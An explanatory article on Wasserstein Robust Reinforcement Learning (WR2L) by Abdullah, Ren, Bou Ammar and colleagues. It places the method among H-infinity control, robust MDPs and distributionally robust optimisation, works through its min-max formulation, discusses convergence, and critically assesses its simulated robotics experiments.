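# Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning by Haitham Bou Ammar and Co-authors

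## Why policies trained in a simulator fail elsewhere, and how control theory guards against it

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something, such as a robot, by trying actions and adjusting its behaviour to earn more of a numerical reward. Trial and error on real machines is slow and sometimes destructive, so engineers usually train the controller in a physics simulator and then move it to the machine. No simulator matches the machine exactly. The simulator's frictions, masses and lengths are estimates, and a controller that has learned to exploit one set of estimates can fail under another. Robust reinforcement learning aims to produce controllers that still work when the estimates are wrong.

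In *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Abdullah, Ren and colleagues proposed a method of this kind, WR2L, which trains a controller against the worst physics within a bounded distance of the simulator's. Mohammed Amin Abdullah, Hang Ren and Haitham Bou Ammar share first authorship. Their co-authors are Jun Wang, Rui Luo, Vladimir Milenkovic and Mingtian Zhang, and all seven listed Huawei R&D UK as an affiliation. The paper appeared as an arXiv preprint on 30 July 2019, and three revisions followed, the last on 16 September.

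Bou Ammar leads the reinforcement learning team at Huawei R&D UK and is an honorary lecturer at University College London, according to AIhub's *Haitham Bou-Ammar*. The biography is undated, so his post may have changed. ML Anthology's *Ammar, Haitham Bou* lists two of his papers at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, including one with Jun Wang.

### A pendulum that got heavier

In *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper expanded into a journal article in 2005, Morimoto and Doya trained two controllers, a standard one and one that faced an adversary during training, to swing a simulated pendulum upright and hold it there. The pendulum was one metre long, weighed 1 kg and had a friction coefficient of 0.01. Both controllers learned the task, and the standard one needed fewer swings. When Morimoto and Doya then raised the weight to 3 kg and the friction coefficient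 to 0.3, only the controller trained against an adversary could still get the pendulum upright.

Both changes were large and were made together, so the experiment does not show which one hurt performance or how small a change would have been enough to do so. But the same pattern appears in newer work with deep neural networks. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto and colleagues wrote that simulation and reality often differ too much for a controller trained in one to work in the other. They added that training on the real machine does not remove the problem, because scarce data leave the controller unprepared for a different friction or a heavier object.

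### Decision processes, policies and returns

The standard mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, a distribution over starting states, and the transition dynamics P, which give the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. For a pendulum, the state is its angle and angular velocity, and the action is a torque.

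A policy π is a rule for picking actions. In a small problem it can be a table; in robotics it is usually a neural network with parameters θ. Running a policy yields a stream of rewards, and the return adds them up, shrinking later ones by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The quantity to maximise is the expected return:

R(π, P) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

When P is known and the states are few, dynamic programming finds the best policy. It assigns each state a value v(s), the expected return from there onwards, and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation:

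v(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Each sweep through the states multiplies the remaining error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.9 about 22 sweeps cut it tenfold. But the result depends on P being right. In *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) observe that optimal solutions can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which in practice are often poor estimates.

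The robust remedy is to replace the single P with an uncertainty set U of possible dynamics and to choose the policy whose worst case is best:

max over π, min over P in U, of R(π, P)

This is a min-max problem, a game between the policy and an adversary who picks the dynamics. The solution depends heavily on what U contains. U should be large enough to include the real machine's dynamics, but not so large that training is wasted on physics that never occurs. A common choice is a ball containing all dynamics within some radius ε of the reference dynamics, which are those of the simulator as built. Defining this ball requires a measure of distance between probability distributions.

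### Measuring the distance between two models

The Wasserstein distance treats a distribution as a pile of earth and asks how much work it takes to reshape one pile into another. Work counts both the amount of earth and how far it travels. In the version that squares the distances, the 2-Wasserstein distance, the definition is

W₂(μ, ν)² = min over transport plans κ of E[ d(x, y)² ]

where d is the ordinary distance between two outcomes, and a transport plan is a joint distribution of x and y that has μ and ν as its two halves.

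Suppose the simulator always puts an object's next position at exactly 0. If the object actually lands at 0.1 every time, all the probability moves by 0.1, and the squared Wasserstein distance from the simulator's prediction is 1 × 0.1² = 0.01. If the object instead lands at 0 in 99% of cases and at 1 in the remaining 1%, the squared distance is also 0.01 × 1² = 0.01. A ball with a squared radius of 0.01 contains both errors, so the adversary can choose either a small constant bias or a rare large miss.

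A constant bias of 0.1 and an accident that causes a displacement of 1 once in a hundred steps have the same mean squared displacement, 0.01, but which does more harm depends on the reward. If the penalty is the squared displacement, the average penalty is 0.01 for both. If the penalty equals the displacement, the average is 0.1 for the bias and 0.01 for the accident. If a robot falls whenever the displacement reaches 0.5, the bias never makes it fall, while the accident does so once in a hundred steps. An adversary with the same budget of 0.01 can cause more falls by making each displacement only as large as needed. A displacement of 0.5 has a square of 0.25, so the adversary can make the robot fall in 0.01/0.25 = 4% of steps.

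Another common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) ), which compares the probabilities of each outcome under two distributions p and q. It does not depend on how far apart the outcomes are, and it is infinite if any outcome is possible under p but has zero probability under q. With the simulator's prediction as q, the divergence is infinite for both the biased model and the accident model, whether the bias is 0.0001 or 10. Swapping p and q reduces the divergence for the accident model to log(1/0.99), or about 0.01, but it stays infinite for the biased model, which has no outcome in common with the simulator's prediction.

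In robotics, a deterministic physics simulator predicts a single next state, and nearly any change in friction moves that state, which makes the KL divergence between the old and new predictions infinite. Adding noise makes the divergence finite, but its size then depends on how much noise is added. For two normal distributions with means 0.1 apart and the same standard deviation, the divergence is 0.5 if the standard deviation is 0.1, and 50 if it is 0.01. The 2-Wasserstein distance is 0.1 in both cases.

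### H-infinity control

Control engineers had been working on model error for some twenty years when Morimoto and Doya brought the engineers' results into reinforcement learning. The main product of that work, H-infinity control, keeps the model and treats any difference between its predictions and the real machine's behavior as the effect of a disturbance w. The disturbance may depend on the machine's state and persist over time, so treating it as random noise would be unsafe, and the engineer designs for the worst w.

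The controller must keep the energy of the error z below β² times the energy of the disturbance w, for every w. This limits the amplification from w to z to β. Suppose the model error acts as an unknown rule that turns z back into w. If this rule is stable and amplifies by less than 1/β, a signal shrinks each time it goes round the loop, and the small gain theorem guarantees that the system stays stable.

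The design problem is again a game, with value

min over u, max over w, of ∫ ( |z|² − β²|w|² ) dt

where u is the control input. The adversary may push the system at any moment and in any pattern, but pays for the energy of the push. What makes the game solvable is that the search over whole trajectories reduces to a condition at each state, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, a continuous-time relative of the Bellman equation with both players in it. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the solution is a quadratic function whose coefficients come from a matrix equation, the Riccati equation. Nonlinear systems seldom allow such a formula.

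Morimoto and Doya contributed a way to learn the solution. They added a penalty on the adversary, β²|w|², to the reward and trained a controller to maximise the total while a "disturber" minimised it. A third component, the critic, estimated the value function. On a linearised pendulum, the learned value function converged to the Riccati solution and the controller and disturber nearly did too, which is good evidence that the method solves the intended game. They then tested the method on a swing-up task, for which no formula was available.

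β is hard to set. When the disturbance enters the dynamics linearly, its worst value is proportional to the slope of the value function divided by β², so for a given slope, halving β makes the disturbance four times as strong. If β is too small, the game has no solution. β also doesn't translate directly into a range of weights or frictions. Morimoto and Doya used 0.22 for the swing-up task and found only by testing that this covered a 3 kg pendulum.

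### Robust Markov decision processes

A second tradition lets the adversary change the transition probabilities. Nilim and El Ghaoui call this adversary "nature" in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, a 2003 conference paper that preceded their 2005 article. For each state and action, nature picks the distribution of the next state from a prescribed set. Garud Iyengar developed the same kind of model in *Robust Dynamic Programming*, also from 2005, and researchers usually credit both.

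The solution is a Bellman equation with one more optimisation inside it:

v(s) = max over a, min over p in U(s, a), of Σ p(s′) · [ r(s, a, s′) + γ v(s′) ]

Suppose that in some state a risky action leads to a future worth 10 with probability 0.9 and to nothing otherwise, while a safe action is worth 8.5 for certain. Ordinary dynamic programming selects the risky action because its expected value is 9. If the data only narrow the probability to between 0.8 and 1, the risky action is worth 8 in the worst case, so the robust policy selects the safe one.

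Nilim and El Ghaoui proved that the value of this game is the same whether the controller or nature commits first. They also showed that, when the uncertainty sets are built from the Kullback-Leibler divergence around observed frequencies, the inner minimisation reduces to a search over a single variable, and robustness adds only a logarithmic factor to the running time. The divergence works well here because the number of states is finite and the sets describe sampling error in counts.

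The equation works because of an assumption called rectangularity. The uncertainty set must be a product of separate sets, one for each state and action (or, in a weaker form, one for each state), so that the adversary's choice of dynamics in one place does not restrict its choice in another. The adversary can then minimise the value at each state separately, and the separate minima combine into one set of dynamics that is worst at every state. A policy's action in one state already places no restriction on its actions in others. As Grand-Clément explains, rectangularity gives the adversary the same freedom, and for a fixed policy the adversary's task becomes an ordinary decision process.

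Without it, much of this no longer holds. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, a single unknown number p governs the transitions out of two states. The adversary's best choice is p = 1 from one state and p = 0 from the other. If the process is sure to start in the second state, the best policy always takes the first action there. If it is equally likely to start in either state, the best policy tosses a coin to choose its action in the second. No single policy is therefore best for every distribution over starting states, so a state-by-state recursion, which ignores that distribution, cannot be right for all of them.

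In general, even computing the worst-case return of a fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Grand-Clément adapts a proof that connects this task to the classic hard problem of deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every point once. In the proof, the only reward is at the starting point, so the adversary tries to delay each return to it for as long as possible. With the right uncertainty set, the longest possible delay is achievable exactly when such a round trip exists.

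Friction is one such shared parameter. If it is high in one state, it is high in every state where the robot touches the floor. A rectangular set that covers the plausible range would let the adversary put ice under one foot and rubber under the other, then swap them at the next step. A policy that works under these conditions will also work under any fixed friction in the range, but it may be more cautious than necessary.

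Memory can also help when the unknown physics stays fixed. In another of Grand-Clément's examples, an adversary chooses once between two sets of dynamics. With γ = 0.9, the best policy that uses only the current state guarantees a return of about 2.4. A policy with memory can infer the dynamics from the first transition and adapt, which raises the guarantee to about 4.3.

### Distributionally robust optimisation

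The third tradition, distributionally robust optimisation, began with one-off decisions under uncertain data. A planner has samples of a random quantity, such as demand or wind, but does not know its distribution. The method considers a set of distributions near the observed samples and picks the decision whose worst expected result over that set is best.

Insoon Yang, a control theorist at Seoul National University, applied the Wasserstein form of this idea to sequential decisions. His 2017 paper used Wasserstein balls in decision processes with finitely many states and rewrote the resulting problems in a form a computer can handle. Yang (2018), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Stochastic Control*, extended the approach to continuous states. In that paper, the next state is a known function f of the current state, the control input and a random disturbance, and the adversary chooses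 the disturbance's distribution from a Wasserstein ball around the empirical one. The adversary can choose a new distribution at every step, after seeing the state and the control input, so the problem separates by state much as it does under rectangularity.

Yang prefers the Wasserstein ball to the Kullback-Leibler ball because a Kullback-Leibler ball around a finite sample excludes every continuous distribution, though the true one may well be continuous. The Kullback-Leibler divergence also ignores the distance between outcomes, so its ball can include irrelevant distributions.

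The difficulty is that a Wasserstein ball contains infinitely many distributions with no finite description. A theorem known as Kantorovich duality gets round this. For a loss g, samples w₁ to wₙ and radius ε, the worst expected loss over the ball equals

min over λ ≥ 0 of { λε² + average over i of max over w of [ g(w) − λ d(w, wᵢ)² ] }

The number λ sets the penalty for moving samples. For a given λ, the adversary moves each sample to wherever the extra loss most exceeds the penalty, and the outer minimisation finds the λ at which the transport limit is just reached. This replaces a search over all distributions with a search over λ and a destination for each sample. In the cliff example, with one sample at 0, a loss of 1 for landing at 0.5 or beyond, and ε² = 0.01, the best λ is 4 and the formula gives 0.04, the same 4% as before.

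Two of Yang's results connect the traditions. First, if the ball is large enough to contain the true distribution with some probability, then the policy's worst-case cost bounds its cost on new data with the same confidence, however many steps the process runs. Second, when the system is linear, the cost is quadratic and a Wasserstein penalty replaces the hard limit on the adversary, a Riccati-type equation gives the solution, much as in H-infinity control.

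Yang's 2018 model places the Wasserstein ball around the distribution of an outside disturbance and keeps the function f fixed. In WR2L, Abdullah and colleagues instead place the ball around the transition dynamics, and the adversary chooses dynamics within it by changing the simulator's dynamics parameters φ, such as friction or the length of a pole. These parameters apply in every state at once, so the uncertainty set is not rectangular and the robust Bellman equation no longer applies.

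## Stating and solving the min-max problem over dynamics

Abdullah and colleagues have no robust Bellman equation to solve, so they search directly over the policy's parameters θ and the simulator's dynamics parameters φ. They alternate between moving φ to lower the expected return and moving θ to raise it. Most of the design work goes into limiting how far φ may move.

### What the adversary may change

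In principle, the adversary could pick any next-state distribution for every state and action. With continuous states, that choice is infinite-dimensional, so the dynamics need a compact description. One option is to predict the next state with a neural network and let the adversary change its weights. *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports that this produced impossible physics, such as a pole whose angle changed while its angular velocity was zero. A policy trained against such a model learns to handle dynamics that no real machine could have.

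Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning keeps the simulator's equations and lets the adversary change only the physical settings, φ. Every φ within sensible limits then describes a possible machine, and the adversary chooses a handful of numbers instead of thousands of weights. However, φ cannot represent effects that the equations leave out. If the simulator has no term for slack in the gears or for a delay between command and motor, no value of φ will produce either.

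The objective is

max over θ, min over φ, of R(θ, φ)

where R(θ, φ) is the expected return of policy θ in a simulator with settings φ. The adversary picks φ knowing θ, and φ stays the same for the whole run. Without a limit on φ the game would be pointless, since the adversary could make the robot too heavy for its motors and every policy would fail.

### Bounding the adversary

The simplest limit would be a range for each parameter, say 20% either side of its reference value. But a 20% change in floor friction can upset a walking robot that would hardly respond to a 20% change in air density. WR2L limits the effect of a change on the robot's motion instead. In its strict form the limit is

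W₂²( P_φ(·|s, a), P_φ₀(·|s, a) ) ≤ ε for every state s and action a

Here ε bounds the squared Wasserstein distance, so ε = 0.02 corresponds to a distance of about 0.14. For a deterministic simulator, the left-hand side is the squared distance between the next states predicted under φ and under φ₀.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* (2020), a later paper on the same problem, criticises existing algorithms that vary simulator parameters "in a heuristic way" without measuring how much the transition probabilities change. It starts from disturbances of the transition probabilities and converts them into disturbances of the state, which makes the problem finite-dimensional. The criticism applies only partly to WR2L, which varies simulator parameters but measures the resulting change in transitions.

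With continuous states, the strict limit is an infinite number of constraints. Abdullah and colleagues replace them with a single average:

W(φ) = E over (s, a) of W₂²( P_φ(·|s, a), P_φ₀(·|s, a) ) ≤ ε

The state-action pairs come from running a policy that picks actions uniformly at random in the reference simulator. Because this policy never changes, the set of permitted dynamics stays fixed. If the pairs came from the policy being trained, the set would change after every update.

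An average can hide large local changes. An average squared distance of 0.02 could mean a squared distance of 2 in 1% of the sampled pairs and 0 in the rest. The random policy used for sampling also visits different states from a trained policy. A legged robot that moves at random soon falls over, so the data contain plenty of falling and little walking. Suppose the 1% of pairs with the large change are those in which the robot moves fast, and the trained policy spends half its time moving fast. The average squared distance along the trained policy's runs is then 1, fifty times the limit. Conversely, a parameter that matters only during a fall counts toward the limit even though it never affects a good walking policy.

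The distance also depends on the units of the state. If the simulator advances in steps of 0.01 seconds, a force that changes the next velocity by 0.1 metres per second changes the next position by roughly 0.001 metres. The squared changes are 0.01 and 0.000001, so unless the designer rescales the state, the distance measures almost only the change in velocity, and a value of ε that suits one robot may not suit another.

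### From a distance to an ellipsoid

Computing W(φ) for each candidate φ takes fresh simulation, so the authors approximate it with a Taylor expansion around the reference settings:

W(φ) ≈ W(φ₀) + ∇W(φ₀)ᵀ(φ − φ₀) + ½ (φ − φ₀)ᵀ H₀ (φ − φ₀)

The first term is zero because the distance from the reference dynamics to themselves is zero. A squared distance is never negative, so φ₀ is also a minimum of W, and the slope there is zero. Only the quadratic term remains, and the constraint becomes

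½ (φ − φ₀)ᵀ H₀ (φ − φ₀) ≤ ε

The matrix H₀ holds the second derivatives of W at φ₀. In a deterministic simulator it equals 2E[JᵀJ], where J holds the derivatives of the next state with respect to the parameters. The permitted parameter settings form an ellipsoid around φ₀ that is short in directions that change the motion a lot and long in directions that barely change it. Changes to different parameters can also offset each other. For a cart on a level, frictionless track, raising the mass and the motor force by the same percentage leaves the acceleration unchanged, so the ellipsoid is very long in that direction.

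The approximation is reliable only near φ₀. For example, a simple pendulum's angular acceleration due to gravity is inversely proportional to its length l. If the reference length is 1 metre, the true squared distance is proportional to (1/l − 1)², while the approximation gives (l − 1)² with the same constant. Halving the length gives a true value of 1 and an approximate value of 0.25, while doubling it gives 0.25 and 1. With a large budget, the adversary could therefore shorten the pendulum well beyond the intended limit but could not lengthen it as far as the limit should allow.

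### The worst-case step

The adversary looks for the φ inside the ellipsoid that gives the lowest return. The return R has no simple formula, so the method uses a linear approximation at the current settings, based on the gradient g of R with respect to φ. The problem is then to minimise gᵀδ, where δ = φ − φ₀, subject to ½ δᵀH₀δ ≤ ε.

A linear function keeps falling as long as one moves against its gradient, so the minimum lies on the surface of the ellipsoid. At that point −g must be perpendicular to the surface, which means −g = λH₀δ for some positive number λ, or δ = −H₀⁻¹g/λ. Substituting this into ½ δᵀH₀δ = ε gives λ = √( gᵀH₀⁻¹g / 2ε ), and the new settings are

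φ = φ₀ − √( 2ε / (gᵀH₀⁻¹g) ) · H₀⁻¹g

For example, with two parameters, H₀ = diag(4, 1), g = (1, 1) and ε = 0.02, the return falls equally fast when either parameter decreases, but the first has four times as much effect on the squared distance. Then H₀⁻¹g = (0.25, 1), gᵀH₀⁻¹g = 1.25, and √(0.04/1.25) is about 0.179, so the step is about (−0.045, −0.179). This step reaches the limit ε, since ½(4 × 0.045² + 0.179²) ≈ 0.02, and four-fifths of that total comes from the second parameter, which alters the transitions less.

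The straight-line approximation predicts that this step lowers the return by 0.224. If both parameters moved equally, each could move only 0.089, and the predicted drop would be 0.179. Dividing by H₀ also makes the result independent of units. If an engineer records a mass in grams instead of kilograms, g and H₀ change so that the formula gives the same physical mass.

The formula is unreliable where the return is nearly flat. Multiplying g by any positive number leaves the step unchanged, so a tiny gradient produces as large a step as a steep one. A policy that has just finished training at φ₀ may do best near φ₀, which makes the true gradient there close to zero. Sampling noise may then determine whether the adversary raises or lowers the friction. The formula also requires H₀ to be invertible, which it is not if some parameter has no effect anywhere in the random policy's data.

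### Estimating slopes from simulator runs

Calculating g exactly would require derivatives through every simulated step, including the moments when a foot strikes the floor and the motion changes abruptly. WR2L uses zero-order estimation instead, which needs only the values of the functions at randomly perturbed settings. For perturbations ξ drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ in each parameter, the gradient estimate is

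g ≈ (1/σ²) · average of ξ · R(θ, φ + ξ)

The average of ξ times the return is positive if a positive ξ tends to come with a higher return. For example, if R = φ² and φ = 1, perturbations of +0.1 and −0.1 give returns of 1.21 and 0.81. The average of 0.1 × 1.21 and −0.1 × 0.81 is 0.02, and dividing by 0.1² gives 2, the exact slope of R at φ = 1.

Random sampling is much noisier. Suppose the return is 1,000 at the current settings and rises by 100 per unit of φ. With σ = 0.1, a single-sample estimate of this gradient of 100 has a standard deviation of about 10,000, because the estimate multiplies the constant 1,000 by ξ/σ². Averaging about 10,000 samples reduces the error to the size of the gradient. A standard remedy is to evaluate each perturbation with both signs and take the difference, which cancels the constant and leaves a standard deviation of about 141 per pair.

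The second-derivative estimate has a similar form:

H₀ ≈ (1/σ²) · average of ( ξξᵀ/σ² − I ) · W(φ₀ + ξ)

where I is the identity matrix. With a single parameter, the factor in brackets is positive for perturbations larger than σ and negative for smaller ones, so the estimate measures how much faster the distance grows further out. If W is exactly ½hξ², the expected value is exactly h. To evaluate W at perturbed settings, the program puts the simulator in each sampled state, applies the sampled action, and compares the next state with the one under φ₀. That takes one simulator step per pair, whereas each value of R takes complete runs.

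Both formulas estimate the derivatives of a smoothed function, in which each value is an average over nearby settings. A small σ reduces the smoothing but makes the estimates noisier. With too few samples, the estimate of H₀ can have negative eigenvalues. The permitted set is then no longer an ellipsoid, and the closed-form step fails. Using fewer parameters in φ helps with these problems, since H₀ has 55 distinct entries for ten parameters and about 50 million for ten thousand network weights.

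### The full loop and the older traditions

The algorithm estimates H₀ once, at the start. It then holds the policy fixed and updates φ repeatedly, with a fresh gradient estimate each time. According to the survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022), this inner loop runs until φ has almost converged. The algorithm then holds φ fixed and improves the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method that limits how much each update changes the policy's action probabilities, before returning to φ. PPO needs no modification, so another policy-learning method could replace it.

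WR2L's adversary sets the physics once per run, whereas the disturbance in H-infinity control can keep pushing the system during the run. Training therefore prepares the policy for a heavier pole but not specifically for a gust of wind, and no counterpart of the small gain theorem guarantees stability. In return, the designer can read the adversary's limits in physical units, which is hard to do with β. If only parameter i changes, the approximate constraint lets it move by up to √(2ε/Hᵢᵢ), where Hᵢᵢ is its diagonal entry in H₀. In the example above, that is 0.1 for the first parameter and 0.2 for the second.

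WR2L gives up the state-by-state calculation of rectangular robust decision processes so that friction stays the same in every state. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) offers a compromise by treating each occurrence of a shared parameter as a separate unknown. The enlarged uncertainty set still contains every model in the original one, and robust value iteration can solve the resulting problem. Each iteration requires a linear program for every state-action pair, which is practical for a finite table of states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) obtains guarantees for continuous states, and the computation it requires does not depend on the number of states, but it also needs an uncertainty set that separates by state.

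Yang's distributionally robust model centres the Wasserstein ball on observed data, which can guide the choice of radius. WR2L centres its ball on a simulator, and simulated data cannot show how far the simulator is from the real machine, so the engineer has to choose the radius ε by judgement. Yang's ball also contains every distribution within its radius, while WR2L's adversary can use only those that some setting of φ produces.

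### Does the loop converge?

In the abstract of the final version, Abdullah and colleagues say their formulation gives "a correct and convergent solver", but that version contains no convergence theorem. The closed-form step solves the approximate problem for φ exactly. This does not show whether the method converges when these steps alternate with policy updates.

Training can cycle forever if the policy adapts fully to the worst physics at each step. For example, let the return be −(θ − φ)², where θ is the policy's single parameter and φ, between −1 and 1, describes the physics. The policy does best when θ matches φ. The most robust choice is θ = 0, whose worst return is −1. Suppose training starts at θ = 0.1, where the worst physics is φ = −1. The policy adapts by moving to θ = −1, where the worst physics is φ = 1. It then moves to θ = 1, where the worst physics is φ = −1 again, and the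 cycle repeats. Each policy in this cycle has a worst-case return of −4.

Small policy steps help if the adversary starts each search from the reference value φ = 0. When θ crosses zero, the adversary then switches the sign of φ, and θ stays close to 0. But if the adversary starts from its previous choice, φ = −1, the gradient keeps it there even after θ has crossed zero and φ = 1 has become worse for the policy. The policy drifts to θ = −1 and gets a perfect return in training, but its worst-case return is −4.

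The difficulty comes from the shape of the return as a function of φ. In *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*, Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) studied algorithms that update both players by gradient steps. These can cycle or diverge when the step sizes are equal, but Lin and colleagues proved that they efficiently find a stationary point of the worst-case objective when the two players use suitably different step sizes and the adversary's problem has no misleading local optima. In WR2L the adversary minimises, so the second condition means that the return is convex in φ. But a robot tuned to one friction often does worse at both lower and higher friction, so its return peaks in the middle and has a low point at each end.

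Alternating gradient steps are not guaranteed to converge in general. Boţ and Böhm (2020), in *Alternating proximal-gradient steps for (stochastic) nonconvex-concave minimax problems*, noted that even simple alternating updates sometimes lacked guarantees, and proved one under a similar condition on the adversary's side. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) gives a counterexample, the function −x² + xy, where x minimises and y maximises. Its solution is (0, 0), but alternating gradient steps do not converge there for any choice of step sizes. If α is the step size for x, each round multiplies the area of any region of starting points by 1 + 2α, so almost all starting points eventually move away from the solution. The example does not prove that WR2L fails, because WR2L confines φ to an ellipsoid and updates it many times per policy update.

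Penalizing the adversary can restore the bowl shape. The 2022 survey describes a case study by Sinha and colleagues on deep Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each action with a neural network. They replaced the hard limit on the disturbance with a penalty, and gradient descent could find the worst case once the penalty was large enough. In the small example, adding 2φ² to the return makes it convex in φ. The worst choice is then φ = −θ, the worst-case return is −2θ², and the best policy is again θ = 0. However, the adversary now stays at the reference value against that policy, so a penalty large enough to make the problem easy can also mean that the policy is tested against little variation.

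The closest available theory came seven years after WR2L. Veeravalli, Bossens and Nitanda (2026), in *Policy Gradient for Continuous-Time Robust Markov Decision Processes*, analysed the same double loop for dynamics given by a differential equation with adjustable parameters. Their algorithm nearly solves the adversary's problem before each policy update, and with exact gradients its error shrinks by a constant factor per iteration. The proof assumes that the dynamics are smooth, that transitions change by a limited amount between adversarial updates, and that, for each player separately, a small gradient implies a nearly optimal choice. Veeravalli and colleagues note that this last condition may need rectangularity, or else a correction that adds a factor to the convergence rate. The smoothness assumption may not hold for walking robots when a foot hits the ground, and WR2L's shared parameters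 are not rectangular, so these results do not supply the missing theorem.

Convergence would also not show that the policy has the right form. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that policies that ignore the past may not be optimal when the dynamics of different states depend on shared parameters.

When φ has only one or two components, an engineer can check the result without a theorem by running the finished policy over a grid of settings and looking for the lowest return. Twenty values for each of two parameters make 400 combinations. With ten parameters, the same grid has about ten trillion combinations, so finding the worst case again depends on an optimiser.

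## Judging the experiments and the alternative methods

WR2L has no convergence theorem, so the case for it rests on its 2019 experiments. Abdullah and colleagues ran them all in simulation. Each time, they trained a policy around reference physics settings, then changed the physics and measured the policy's return.

### The 2019 tests

The simplest tests varied one parameter. In cart-pole, a standard task in which a sliding cart balances a pole, the pole length ranged from 0.3 to 3.0. The time a pole takes to topple grows with the square root of its length, so the policy has about a third as much time to react with the shortest pole as with the longest. For two simulated robots, the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker, Abdullah and colleagues varied torso density around a reference value of 1,750. A denser torso makes the robot heavier without making its motors stronger.

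Other tests varied two parameters at once and compared policies trained at several radii. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the radii included ε = 0.005 and ε = 0.03. Because ε bounds a squared distance, this sixfold increase lets each parameter move only about 2.4 times as far under the quadratic approximation.

Robust training lowered peak performance. A policy trained on one set of physics can time its movements for that robot, so its return is high there and drops when the physics change. Training against an adversary favours movements that also work on a heavier robot, and these may be slower on the reference one. Suppose a fast gait earns 4,000 on the reference robot and 500 on a heavy one, while a cautious gait earns 3,000 and 2,500. If the radius is large enough to include the heavy robot, the min-max objective selects the cautious gait. But that gait has a higher average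 return only if the policy runs on the heavy robot more than a third of the time.

The largest tests used 1,000 systems that differed in 11 parameters for Hopper or 21 for HalfCheetah. WR2L's returns clustered near 3,000 on Hopper and near 4,500 on HalfCheetah. Ordinary PPO's returns clustered near 1,000 on Hopper and spread widely on HalfCheetah. The rules of the two tasks may explain the different patterns. In the standard versions, a Hopper run ends when the robot falls, so a gait that fails early loses the rest of the reward. A HalfCheetah run continues to the time limit however badly the robot moves.

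A threefold gap on Hopper is good evidence that ordinary training was fragile and that WR2L helped, but weaker evidence that the adversary found the worst case. If each parameter does harm in one half of its range and the tester draws all of them independently, a random Hopper system has all 11 parameters on the harmful side once in 2,048 draws, and a random HalfCheetah system has all 21 there about once in two million. Testing on a thousand random systems therefore mostly measures average performance across varied physics.

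Domain randomisation trains for that average directly. It draws new physical parameters at random for each training run, and roboticists were already using it by 2019. Abdullah and colleagues did not compare WR2L with it, so some or all of WR2L's advantage over PPO may come from training on varied physics rather than from the adversary.

Testing one policy on many systems also cannot show how much the result depends on luck in training. Two PPO runs that differ only in their random seed can produce policies of very different quality, so measuring that variation requires repeating the training.

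### Forces, actions and sampled systems

The comparison included two robust methods. In robust adversarial reinforcement learning, from Pinto and colleagues, a second network learns to push on the robot with limited force while the policy learns to withstand the pushes. In action-robust training, which Tessler, Efroni and Mannor proposed in 2019, an adversary either occasionally replaces the policy's action or mixes its own action into every one.

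The tests varied the robot's physical parameters, which neither adversary changes. A downward push can imitate extra weight, for example, but it does not make a limb harder to accelerate. WR2L therefore had an advantage on these tests, and a test with sudden pushes or faulty motors could have favoured the other methods.

EPOpt (Rajeswaran et al., 2016) is a closer rival. It samples many sets of physical parameters, runs the policy in each, and trains only on the runs with the lowest returns. Abdullah and colleagues did not run it because its code was unavailable. The experiments therefore do not directly test a central argument for WR2L, that following a gradient finds harmful parameters better than sampling does.

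The argument is plausible when there are many parameters. Suppose the return falls linearly in one direction, the permitted set is rescaled to a sphere, and every sampled system lies on its surface. A perfect gradient step then achieves the largest possible drop in return. The worst tenth of random samples achieves, on average, 98% of that drop with two parameters, 52% with 11, and 38% with 21.

However, WR2L's gradient estimates are noisy, and a search from one starting point can miss low returns on the other side of the reference physics. Random samples would cover both sides. Experiments are needed to find out which effect matters more on a real control task.

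### Other routes to Wasserstein robustness

Later researchers avoided searching over simulator settings altogether. *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Wasserstein Constraint* puts a separate Wasserstein ball around the next-state distribution of every state and action. The uncertainty set is then rectangular, and Kantorovich duality turns the robust Bellman equation into a search for a bad state near each predicted one:

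u(x) = min over a and λ ≥ 0 of { c(x, a) + γλδ + γ E[ max over z of ( u(z) − λκ(z, y) ) ] }

Here c is the cost of a step, u is the total discounted cost, y is the next state the simulator produces, and δ is the adversary's budget. The function κ is the penalty for moving y to z, for example half the squared distance. The method needs no adjustable friction or mass, only the slope of the learned cost function u. When u is smooth and λ is large, the worst z is roughly y + ∇u(y)/λ, a small step towards higher cost. The paper's closed-form expression has a minus sign instead of the plus, which would move the state towards lower cost, but its alternative step-by-step search correctly moves it towards higher cost.

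The drawback of this convenience is that the adversary can move the state in ways that no change in friction or mass would produce. The only experiment used cart-pole and compared the method with an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, which learns a policy and a value function together. Both trained at the default push of 10 and the default pole mass of 0.1. With pushes of around 100, the robust policy kept the pole up for longer. When the pole mass passed 1.25, both policies failed abruptly.

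Derman and Mannor (2020), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning*, connected robustness to regularisation, which penalises complicated or steep functions during learning. If the value changes by at most L per unit of distance, an adversary that moves the next state by an average distance r can lower its expected value by at most Lr. Subtracting γLr at every step therefore gives a safe lower estimate without computing any worst case. With L = 5, r = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty is 0.45 per step, or 4.5 over an endless run. The estimate can be very pessimistic if the value is steep only near a cliff edge that the policy never approaches. Derman and Mannor proved that their regularised value is a lower bound on the Wasserstein-robust value and extended the result to linear approximations for large state spaces.

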